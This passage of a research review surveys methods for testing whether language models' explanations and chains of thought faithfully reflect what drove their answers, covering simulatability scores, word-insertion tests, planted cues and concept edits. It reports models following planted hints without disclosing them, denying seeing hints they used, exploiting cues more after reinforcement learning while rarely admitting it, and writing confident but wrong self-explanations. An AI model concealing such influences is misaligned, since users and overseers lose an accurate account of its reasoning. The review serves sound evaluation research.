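| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

In this study, unlike the earlier ones, chains of thought had a large advantage over post-hoc rationales. Length doesn't explain the advantage, since for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, the two averaged 31 and 26 words respectively.

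However, the judge's prompt contained the questions and the first answer but not the passage. Any explanation that quoted the passage therefore gave the judge material it needed to answer the second question, even if the explanation revealed nothing about the model. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points, more than Llama's post-hoc rationales did.

Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain of thought when the judge was predicting another model's answers. When it predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own chains added 24.0 points, those from Qwen2.5 7B added 22.8 and those from Mistral 7B added 19.0. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. Giving the judge the passage in both conditions would test that smaller part better.

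Some of the gain may be leakage, because two questions about one passage can overlap so much that a rationale for the first also answers the second. In one of the paper's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought already includes the fact that no such office appears in the passage, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

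The ranking of explanations also depended partly on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, Llama's chains of thought still added 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

### Who chooses the questions

In the January study, students without rationales were right 82% of the time on follow-up questions that changed a quantity word, such as "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and 36% of the time on those that changed an assumption. This 46-point difference was much larger than the 2-point difference the rationales made. In one example of a changed assumption, the original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up was whether they could if somebody altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

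What the question writer sees also matters. Chen and colleagues showed the writer the rationale, which produces questions that the rationale is likely to cover. In Hong and Roth's January study, the language models that wrote questions saw only the original question and answer, so a rationale could be accurate but irrelevant to the follow-up. Showing the rationale suits a test of whether it is true of the model, while withholding it is closer to a user asking whatever comes to mind next.

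A set of questions can also fail to expose a misleading rationale. The model in the horse example again answers "yes" only because the question begins with "could", but explains that people can ride horses. If the follow-ups ask whether various other actors could ride a horse, the rationale will have perfect precision. "Could Chuck Norris ride a mouse?" would be a better test, because a reader with the rationale and some common sense will predict "no", while the model's shortcut produces "yes". An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut should include questions on which the shortcut and the rationale lead to different answers.

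Chen and colleagues think users and developers should choose the range of questions based on what they need to predict. This makes results from different settings hard to compare. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on open-ended prompts and found that their explanations helped none of five simulators, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After training, the models' explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests its tasks may explain why its results are less favourable than those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

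### Precise but narrow rationales

The rationale "People can ride horses" lets a reader predict answers about almost anyone, although the predictions may be wrong for newborn babies. "Chuck Norris has ridden horses in films" supports few predictions about anyone else, but they will probably be right. Scoring on precision alone would favour the narrower rationale, and a model could raise its score by never making general claims.

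Generality is meant to prevent this, but it measures how varied the predictable questions are, not how many there are. If the simulator can make a prediction for only two of ten questions, and those two are on unrelated subjects, the rationale can score higher than one that lets it make predictions for nine questions about different birds. An evaluator should therefore also report how many questions were predictable. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision, so there is little sign that broader rationales have to be less accurate.

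Whether a narrow rationale should score well depends on its use. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for thousands of questions needs rationales that help them predict how it will answer most of them. A patient who wants to know why a model advised against a supplement needs the reason that applies to them. A broad principle about healthy living would be worse for that patient, even if it predicted many other answers.

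There should still be a minimum, because even a rationale that adds nothing to the answer can be precise. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" correctly predicts the answer to "Is Chuck Norris able to ride a horse?", but so does the original answer alone. The only way to avoid crediting such a rationale is to compare its predictions with those made from the answer alone.

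## Whether rationales add anything a strong predictor does not already know

Comparing a simulator's accuracy with and without rationales matters more as simulators improve. A capable language model can often guess how another model will answer "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?" because the two have learned much the same facts. If it correctly predicts 85% of the other model's answers after reading the rationales, it might have predicted 80% without them.

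### Reading a rise from 80% to 85%

As a raw gain, a rise from 80% to 85% is five percentage points. But the simulator started with only 20 errors in every 100 predictions, and the rationales removed five of them, so they fixed a quarter of the errors. The two ways of counting can rank results differently:

| Accuracy without rationales | With | Raw gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
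| 50% | 55% | 5 | 10% |
| 80% | 85% | 5 | 25% |
| 95% | 96% | 1 | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | −5 | −100% |

The raw gain tells a user how many fewer mistakes to expect. The share of errors is better for comparing rationales from different models, since some models are easier to predict than others and leave less room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues use the second measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) and call it Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

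NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations fixed every error, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they caused more errors than they fixed. In the paper, explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B each raised prediction accuracy by about 7.4 percentage points. Claude's answers were easier to predict without explanations, which left fewer errors to fix, so its NSG was higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.24.

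NSG becomes unstable when the simulator is already very accurate without explanations. At a baseline accuracy of 95%, a one-point error in the measured accuracy with explanations changes NSG by 20 points, compared with about three points at a baseline of 70%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which will get worse as simulators improve.

### Patients, employees and census records

Six of the paper's seven datasets are tables of records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers. Mayne and colleagues turned each record into a short description and asked a model a yes/no question about it, for example whether a man in his forties with normal cholesterol has heart disease. The follow-up question was about another real record that differed in at most two features. In the seventh dataset, Moral Machine, the question is whom a self-driving car should spare.

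Using real records keeps the follow-up questions plausible and close to the originals. A follow-up that is too different from the original mainly tests what else the model has learned, as the question about turtles and sharks did.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five simulators received the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question, then predicted the model's answer to the follow-up with and without its explanation. NSG ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points.

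The gain depended on the simulator as well as on the model that wrote the explanation. The last column here follows from the published accuracies:

| Simulator | Without explanations | With | Raw gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
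| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The last column falls from about a third to about a quarter as the simulators get stronger. It would be roughly constant if the stronger simulators gained less only because they had less room to improve, so the fall suggests that they could already predict some of what the explanations helped the others predict. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two strongest simulators come from far fewer predictions. An even stronger simulator might gain still less, or it might make better use of the same explanations.

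Part of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the simulators. When a model's answer stayed the same on the follow-up question, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. Mayne and colleagues count this in favour of explanations. However, any text that made a simulator more likely to predict the original answer would also lower this error rate, even if it revealed nothing about the model's reasons.

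No explanation could have achieved an NSG of 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models each follow-up question many times and calculated the score of a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer. That simulator's NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 34.9%. So the explanations could have conveyed much more than they did.

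The averages also hide failures. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on Moral Machine, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for most of the larger ones. But the definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

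### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

A positive NSG shows that the text helped, but not that the help came from anything the model knew about itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping explanations. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured NSG again:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
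|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, simulators predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from other models' explanations, and all the differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the follow-up, she had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

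But the swapped explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. With baseline accuracy near 70%, a model's own explanation raised accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than a swapped one. Most of the benefit therefore came from arguments that another model could have supplied. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the two conditions also used slightly different sets of simulators, which could explain some of this small difference.

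Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. Some models could have drawn on their own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had an advantage. Alternatively, a model may have habits, such as giving a lot of weight to time at a company, that shape both its explanations and its later answers. Its explanations would then be informative about its behaviour even if it never inspected its own workings.

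### Unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got much less favourable results in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026). They looked for surprising behaviour in models' replies to real user prompts. For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The model usually claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, although it can return values as high as 11.

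An investigating model then tried to find the cause by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 when the edit renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to test.

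Simulators had to tell the true claims from the false ones. They saw the original prompt and reply, either alone or with the model's own explanation of its behaviour. In this test, explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B helped none of the five simulators.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigators' reports, which listed causes and the edits that supported them. The trained models' explanations could help weak simulators but mislead strong ones. For example, if an explanation pointed to the right prediction 65% of the time, following it would help a simulator that is right 55% of the time on its own but hurt one that is right 75% of the time.

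The form of the training data may help explain why the trained explanations were so often confident and wrong. The training reports contained measured results, such as how often an error occurred after an edit. A model that learns to write such reports can reproduce their precise claims without having run any experiments. In a separate test where users stated their opinion in the prompt, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

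### Why the two results conflict

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% on Mayne and colleagues' questions but gave no benefit on Karvonen and colleagues'. Only Karvonen and colleagues turned off the model's separate reasoning stage, but the tasks also differed in several ways that probably matter more.

The records in the first study have a short list of named features. An explanation that mentions age and chest pain covers much of what could change in the follow-up, and the simulator only has to apply it. In an open-ended prompt, almost any phrase could affect the answer. One model picked *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. A reader would not expect from that reason that the model picked the show in all 30 replies when the show came first in the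 list, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A model that makes an ordinary medical judgment can repeat the usual medical reasons, which may well be close to what influenced it, but there are no standard good reasons for misreading a function. Accordingly, Karvonen and colleagues asked the model afterwards why it had behaved as it did, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked for an answer and an explanation together.

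The simulators also started with different amounts of information. The first study's baseline included a yes/no answer, while the second's included the model's full reply, which could already contain clues to the cause. From the prompts and replies alone, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 73% of the true claims about Gemma 3 27B and 74% of the false ones. Three tools that read Gemma's internal activations didn't improve Claude's predictions either. Some of the claims may be impossible to judge without running the experiment, which could partly explain why the explanations didn't help.

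One of Mayne and colleagues' additional tests supports the idea that the task matters. They used written questions about social stereotypes, with follow-ups from a language model instead of a table, and NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These questions differ from the medical and financial records in both subject and format, so the test doesn't show which caused the fall.

The studies also disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about edits, using the same 23,944 examples of one model's behaviour for both. If a model had privileged access to its own workings, it should have learned to predict itself better than the other model did. It didn't, whichever model the examples described. The test used yes/no predictions rather than written explanations, and more training might have revealed an advantage. Still,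 the result makes introspection a less convincing explanation for the small differences in the swapping experiment.

### Simulators that bypass the rationale

A rationale can also appear useless because the simulator does not use it. Poché and colleagues investigated this in September 2026 with the setup described earlier, in which simulators learn from examples of a classifier's decisions and then predict its decisions on new texts. They compared three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the task and the class names, the second added 20 examples with the classifier's decisions, and the third added a rationale for each example.

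The simulators made mostly the same predictions whatever they read. Any two kinds of prompt in the study, including some with other kinds of explanation, led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. Rationales did not reliably improve accuracy over the examples alone for Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B or Phi-4, and they made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate.

The clearest evidence comes from film reviews. The classifier mislabeled about half of them, as in the other tests. Given only the class names, every simulator matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. But across all the prompts, the simulators matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, because they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's mistakes.

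Simulators generally scored lower when told to reproduce the classifier's output even where they would disagree with it. In the tests with hidden class names, the "explanation" that only revealed those names scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than the no-explanation baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results are limited evidence against self-explanations, because the rationales came from a two-billion-parameter language model explaining the decisions of a separate classifier. The rationales may also have contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that their results could mean either that the explanations were uninformative or that the simulators failed to use informative ones. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations clearly changed the simulators' predictions, so simulators don't always ignore explanations.

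Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, enough repeated samples for stable estimates, and new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve by itself. Their data support the last suggestion. Explanations of all kinds helped most when the simulators had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

### Training models to be predictable from their reasoning

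If a model's reasoning reveals too little about its behaviour, developers can try to train it to reveal more. Hase and Potts do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026). A model answers a question, and a simulator reads the model's chain of thought and predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. Training makes chains more likely if they lead to correct predictions and less likely if they don't. If none of the model's chains leads to a correct prediction, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite one.

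They applied the method to two kinds of question. In the first, the prompt contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the simulator had to predict what the model would answer without it. Training discouraged the model from hiding the influence of cues, but not from following them. One user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that it would normally call this wrong but would adjust its answer to match her view.

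The second kind used general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals, or replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only the changed questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's. This is one remedy for bypassing, because a simulator that answers the question itself will predict the model's answer incorrectly.

The results were much better with cues. On e-SNLI's underlying task, the simulator's detection rate for answers changed by a cue rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. On the general questions, accuracy rose by only about two points. Karvonen and colleagues cite a gain of 35 points with cues and 2 without as a sign that tests with planted cues may overstate a method's general performance. The contrast is real, but the 35-point gain is in G-mean, which combines the rate of detecting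 influence with the rate of correctly ruling it out, while the 2-point gain is in ordinary accuracy.

A second simulator, given the model's answer but not its reasoning, showed where the gains came from. With cues, this simulator improved little, so the new reasoning must have made the difference. On general questions about everyday morality and law, it improved as well, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. On two other tasks, the advantage of having the reasoning grew only from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. There was no improvement on the general questions in a broad test of factual knowledge.

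The models' gains were also fairly specific. They became better at acknowledging new cues of the same kind, but improved little on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Neither training on cues nor training on the general questions carried over to the other. As with training for LAS, evaluators should repeat the test with simulators that had no part in the training, and Karvonen and colleagues' results are a good reason to include stronger simulators.

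### What a sound experiment needs

An experiment should measure how much a rationale adds to everything else the simulator can use. The baseline should include the original question, the model's answer and any other text the simulator sees alongside the rationale. If the answer appears only with the rationale, the rationale will get credit for what the answer alone reveals. When Mayne and colleagues removed the original question and answer from the baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations went from scoring as the least useful to the most useful. The model almost always gave the same answer, so seeing one of its answers made the others much easier to predict.

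The experiment also needs rationales from other models that gave the same answer, and simulators of different strengths. These invented accuracies show how the controls work together:

| What the simulator reads besides the question and answer | Weak simulator | Strong simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 80% |
| A restatement of the answer | 66% | 80% |
| Another model's rationale for the same answer | 72% | 84% |
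| The model's own rationale | 74% | 85% |

The model's own rationale has an NSG of 35% with the weak simulator and 25% with the strong one. Of the 14 points the weak simulator gains, six come from rereading the answer, perhaps because this makes it less likely to predict a change. Another six come from an argument that a different model could have written, and only two are specific to the model that gave the answer. The strong simulator gains nothing from rereading the answer, four points from the general argument and one from the part specific to the model.

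Every row must use the same follow-up questions and simulators. The questions should include enough cases where the model behaves in ways the simulator would not expect, since agreement on easy questions reveals little. An evaluator who selects only surprising cases should report results for ordinary questions separately, because a rationale that helps with rare mistakes may add almost nothing in everyday use.

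## Changing the input to see whether the stated reason mattered

A simulator's predictions give indirect evidence of faithfulness, because an accurate account of a model should help somebody predict what it will do. An evaluator can also test the rationale more directly by changing the model's input. If adding a word to the question changes the answer, a faithful rationale for the new answer should mention that word. And if a rationale cites a fact from the input as its reason, removing that fact should tend to change the answer.

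Neither inference is certain. A new word can change an answer by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input, so a rationale that cites that part may be partly right. Removing a reason the model used may also leave the answer unchanged if another reason supports it. If a passage mentions that Chuck Norris grew up on a ranch and that he rode horses in films, a model that cites the ranch would probably still answer "yes" if the ranch were removed.

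### Adding a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a counterfactual test, which adds words to the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and the model has to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral" because not all men are tall. When the test changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction", which is reasonable. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour, so the test counts it as unfaithful.

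Atanasova and colleagues trained a T5-Base editor, modelled on MiCE, to find such words. It tried four insertions at each of four places in the input. They also tried the same number of random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows the results for the explanation system with the most failures on each dataset. The task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Share of all inputs |
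|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Each input had up to 32 insertions and counted as a failure if even one unmentioned word changed the answer, so the CoS-E figure does not mean that 59% of the explanations were unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could find more failures and warn against reading the figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 insertions per input, written by a GPT model to make sense in context, so its rates would not be comparable with these.

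The score also depends on which insertions are counted. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that answer questions about images, and counts an insertion as a failure only if it changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. If only 2% of insertions change the answer, a model that never mentions any of them still scores 98%. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the insertions that did change the answer.

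Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that inserting a word may change the answer by shifting the model's focus. They expect this to be rare, and argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway because adding it changed the answer. That seems right for a user who wants to know what the answer depends on, but an explanation that omits the word may still be right about other things.

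### Keeping only the stated reason

Their second test checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer, by building a new input from the explanation and running the model on it. In one example, the first sentence describes people standing and talking outside a building, and the second says that they "are having a chat before going into the work building". The model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the input was just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment", so the stated reason could not have produced "neutral" by itself. The original answer may have depended on the work building, which the explanation left out.

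This test found failures in 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI inputs and 23% to 40% of ComVE inputs. The e-SNLI figure is low partly because the test could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. The test relied on stock phrases such as "X is the same as Y", and Atanasova and colleagues couldn't find a way to apply it to CoS-E. A rebuilt input can also be so odd that the model changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

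Deleting the stated reason from the input instead would avoid having to write a new input, but it unfairly favours long rationales. If a rationale cites every word of the question, deleting those words leaves nothing to answer. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) criticise an existing redaction test for not limiting the number of words removed.

### How strongly each word matters

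The insertion test has the same weakness. A rationale that repeats the entire input always includes the inserted word, so it passes every time, even though it doesn't help a reader tell which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which checks whether rationales mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

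The CCT also measures how far each insertion moves the model's probabilities. The original test would count a rise from 49% to 51% as a change of answer and ignore a rise from 1% to 49%. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion, the size of the shift is the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × the sum over answers x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is the Pearson correlation between the total variation distance (TVD) and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it does not).

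Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 when asked whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. An evaluator adds one of four words before "horse", each time in a fresh copy of the question:

| Word | Probability of "yes" | Answer | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 0.10 | no | 0.80 |
| wild | 0.40 | no | 0.50 |
| sleepy | 0.80 | yes | 0.10 |
| brown | 0.90 | yes | 0 |

The model writes a new rationale each time. If the rationales mention "toy" and "wild" but not the other two words, the correlation is 0.60 / √(0.41 × 1), or 0.94. Here, 0.60 is the sum of the products of the two variables' deviations from their means, and 0.41 and 1 are the sums of their squared deviations. Other patterns give these results:

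| Words mentioned | Answer changes left unmentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| toy, wild | 0 of 2 | 0.94 |
| toy | 1 of 2 | 0.81 |
| toy, wild, sleepy | 0 of 2 | 0.63 |
| toy, brown | 1 of 2 | 0.16 |
| all four | 0 of 2 | undefined |

Rationales that repeat everything pass the insertion test, but they get no CCT score because the correlation is undefined without some variation in what they mention. The two tests also rank the second and third rows differently. Rationales that mention three words do better on the insertion test, while those that mention only the most influential word do better on the CCT.

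Siegel and colleagues found a similar disagreement in real explanations. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Answer changes left unmentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The model's explanations scored best on the insertion test and worst on the CCT when the dataset was ECQA. The model was imitating ECQA's human explanations, which are long and repeat much of the question, so its own explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected its answer. Writing the explanation before the answer raised the CCT score on ComVE but lowered it on the other two datasets.

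Both tests detect mentions by matching words, so they would miss a synonym and would count "the horse's colour is irrelevant, although it is brown" as citing the colour. They also don't measure the quality of the argument. When Siegel and colleagues added "joyous" to a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage, Llama 2 70B changed its answer on whether the horses were scrawny from neutral to no. Its explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny," is a poor argument, but it does mention the word that changed the answer.

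### The advantage of short rationales

The 2025 follow-up applied these tests to 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It found that the CCT favours concise explanations, because random insertions rarely affect the model's answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5 72B's answer.

The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned can favor short rationales when few insertions change the answer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer. Its short rationales mention 50% of the words that change the answer and 10% of those that don't, while its long rationales mention 90% and 50%, respectively. The gap is 40 percentage points in both cases, but the correlation is 0.13 for the short rationales and 0.08 for the long ones. If half of the insertions had changed the answer, both correlations would be 0.44. The ranking of the two styles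 therefore depends partly on which words the evaluator inserted.

Siegel and colleagues propose a different score, F-AUROC, to avoid this. They ask each model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words the explanations mention against the share of unimportant words they mention. The score is the area under the outer edge of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if some length separates the two kinds of word perfectly.

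Larger models scored higher on this measure than smaller ones from the same family, and models that were more accurate at the tasks also scored higher. Siegel and colleagues are cautious about the reason. On common-sense questions, a competent model probably uses the same considerations people would, so training it to give explanations people like could raise its score even if it can't report how it decides. The result may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the model's real reason.

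### Planting a cue

A planted cue is a stronger test than random adjectives of whether a model will disclose an embarrassing influence. The evaluator adds something that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keeps the cases where the model switches to B. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

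Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their work, they added features such as an expert's suggested answer to difficult reasoning questions, and the models' answers shifted while their reasoning didn't mention the features. Later experiments put numbers on disclosure:

| Models | Date | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25% |
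| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B | December 2025 | 20% or less in every setting |
| 12 open-weight reasoning models | March 2026 | 39.7% to 89.9% |

Barez and colleagues cite the first two figures. That experiment used six kinds of cue, and the chains of thought that left out a cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further test, reinforcement learning made a model exploit cues more often, but the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it.

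Young's experiment used the same six kinds of cue on 498 multiple-choice questions. Seed-1.6-Flash, from ByteDance, had the lowest disclosure rate and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. The rate also varied widely by type of cue, averaging 53.9% across the models when the cue was a user's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" cues. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate for a model can therefore be misleading.

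The table's 2025 and 2026 results come from different models, questions and methods for recognising an acknowledgement, so they also don't establish that models became much more open between those years. When Young applied three such methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates varied by 12.9 percentage points. For cues based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely above chance.

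Young used a simple keyword search and found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. He suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. The final answers may instead omit the cue because they are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

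Disclosure rates have the same flaw as the insertion test, because they count only cases where the cue changed the answer. A model that attributed every answer to the professor would have a perfect rate. The trained Qwen3-8B in Karvonen and colleagues' study nearly did this with users' opinions. Evaluators should therefore report false acknowledgements alongside the disclosure rate.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

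Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A few sentences can't include everything that influenced an answer, so a missing cue doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava tested this argument on the three small models in the table, whose low rates come from that experiment.

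They sampled each model many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains that reached the planted answer would mention the cue. With 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B, this chance approached 90% when the cue was the professor's opinion. Extra samples made little difference for cues hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. They take the increase as evidence that many omissions are due to limited space, but sampling more chains doesn't give any one chain more room. The measure is also generous, because most users read only one chain. If every chain had just a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be about 90%.

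Their other evidence is more persuasive. They found that a cue could influence an answer through the chain of thought even when the model did not mention the cue there. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to answer B. The model would have used the argument to reach its answer rather than adding it afterwards.

This is a good reason not to treat a disclosure rate as a measure of overall faithfulness. But the omission can still mislead, because a reader who sees only the argument for B can't tell that the model would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C.

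### From words to concepts

Changing one word at a time can miss an influence that several words convey. If a job application contains "Mr", "he" and "his wife", deleting any one of them leaves the applicant's gender obvious, so each deletion will seem to show that gender doesn't matter.

Matton and colleagues (2025) address this by estimating the causal effect of whole concepts. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) summarises the approach as comparing what a model's explanations present as important with what its reactions to edits show to be important. In the job application, an evaluator would change every sign of gender together, measure how much the decision shifted, and check how often the explanations gave gender as a reason. Repeating this for experience or education would show whether the explanations emphasise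 the concepts that affect the decision most.

This works when several words express one concept, but not when two concepts are each sufficient on their own, like the ranch and the films. The edits also need care, because changing an applicant's gender might make other details of the application unusual.

Editing a whole concept in the input can reveal influences that few people would think to insert as a test. Siegel and colleagues mention a study of eight models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found that applicants' gender, race and religion affected the decisions without being mentioned in the models' explanations, as did their fluency in Spanish and the formality of their writing.

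### Comparing what the answer and the rationale draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It doesn't edit the meaning of the input.

The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To calculate the value for one token (a word or piece of a word), CC-SHAP hides various subsets of the other tokens and averages how much adding this token changes the probability of the model's output. It then divides each token's value φⱼ by the total size of all the values:

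rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

An explanation has many words, so the method calculates these ratios for every word the model writes and averages them. This gives one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists and ranges from −1 to 1.

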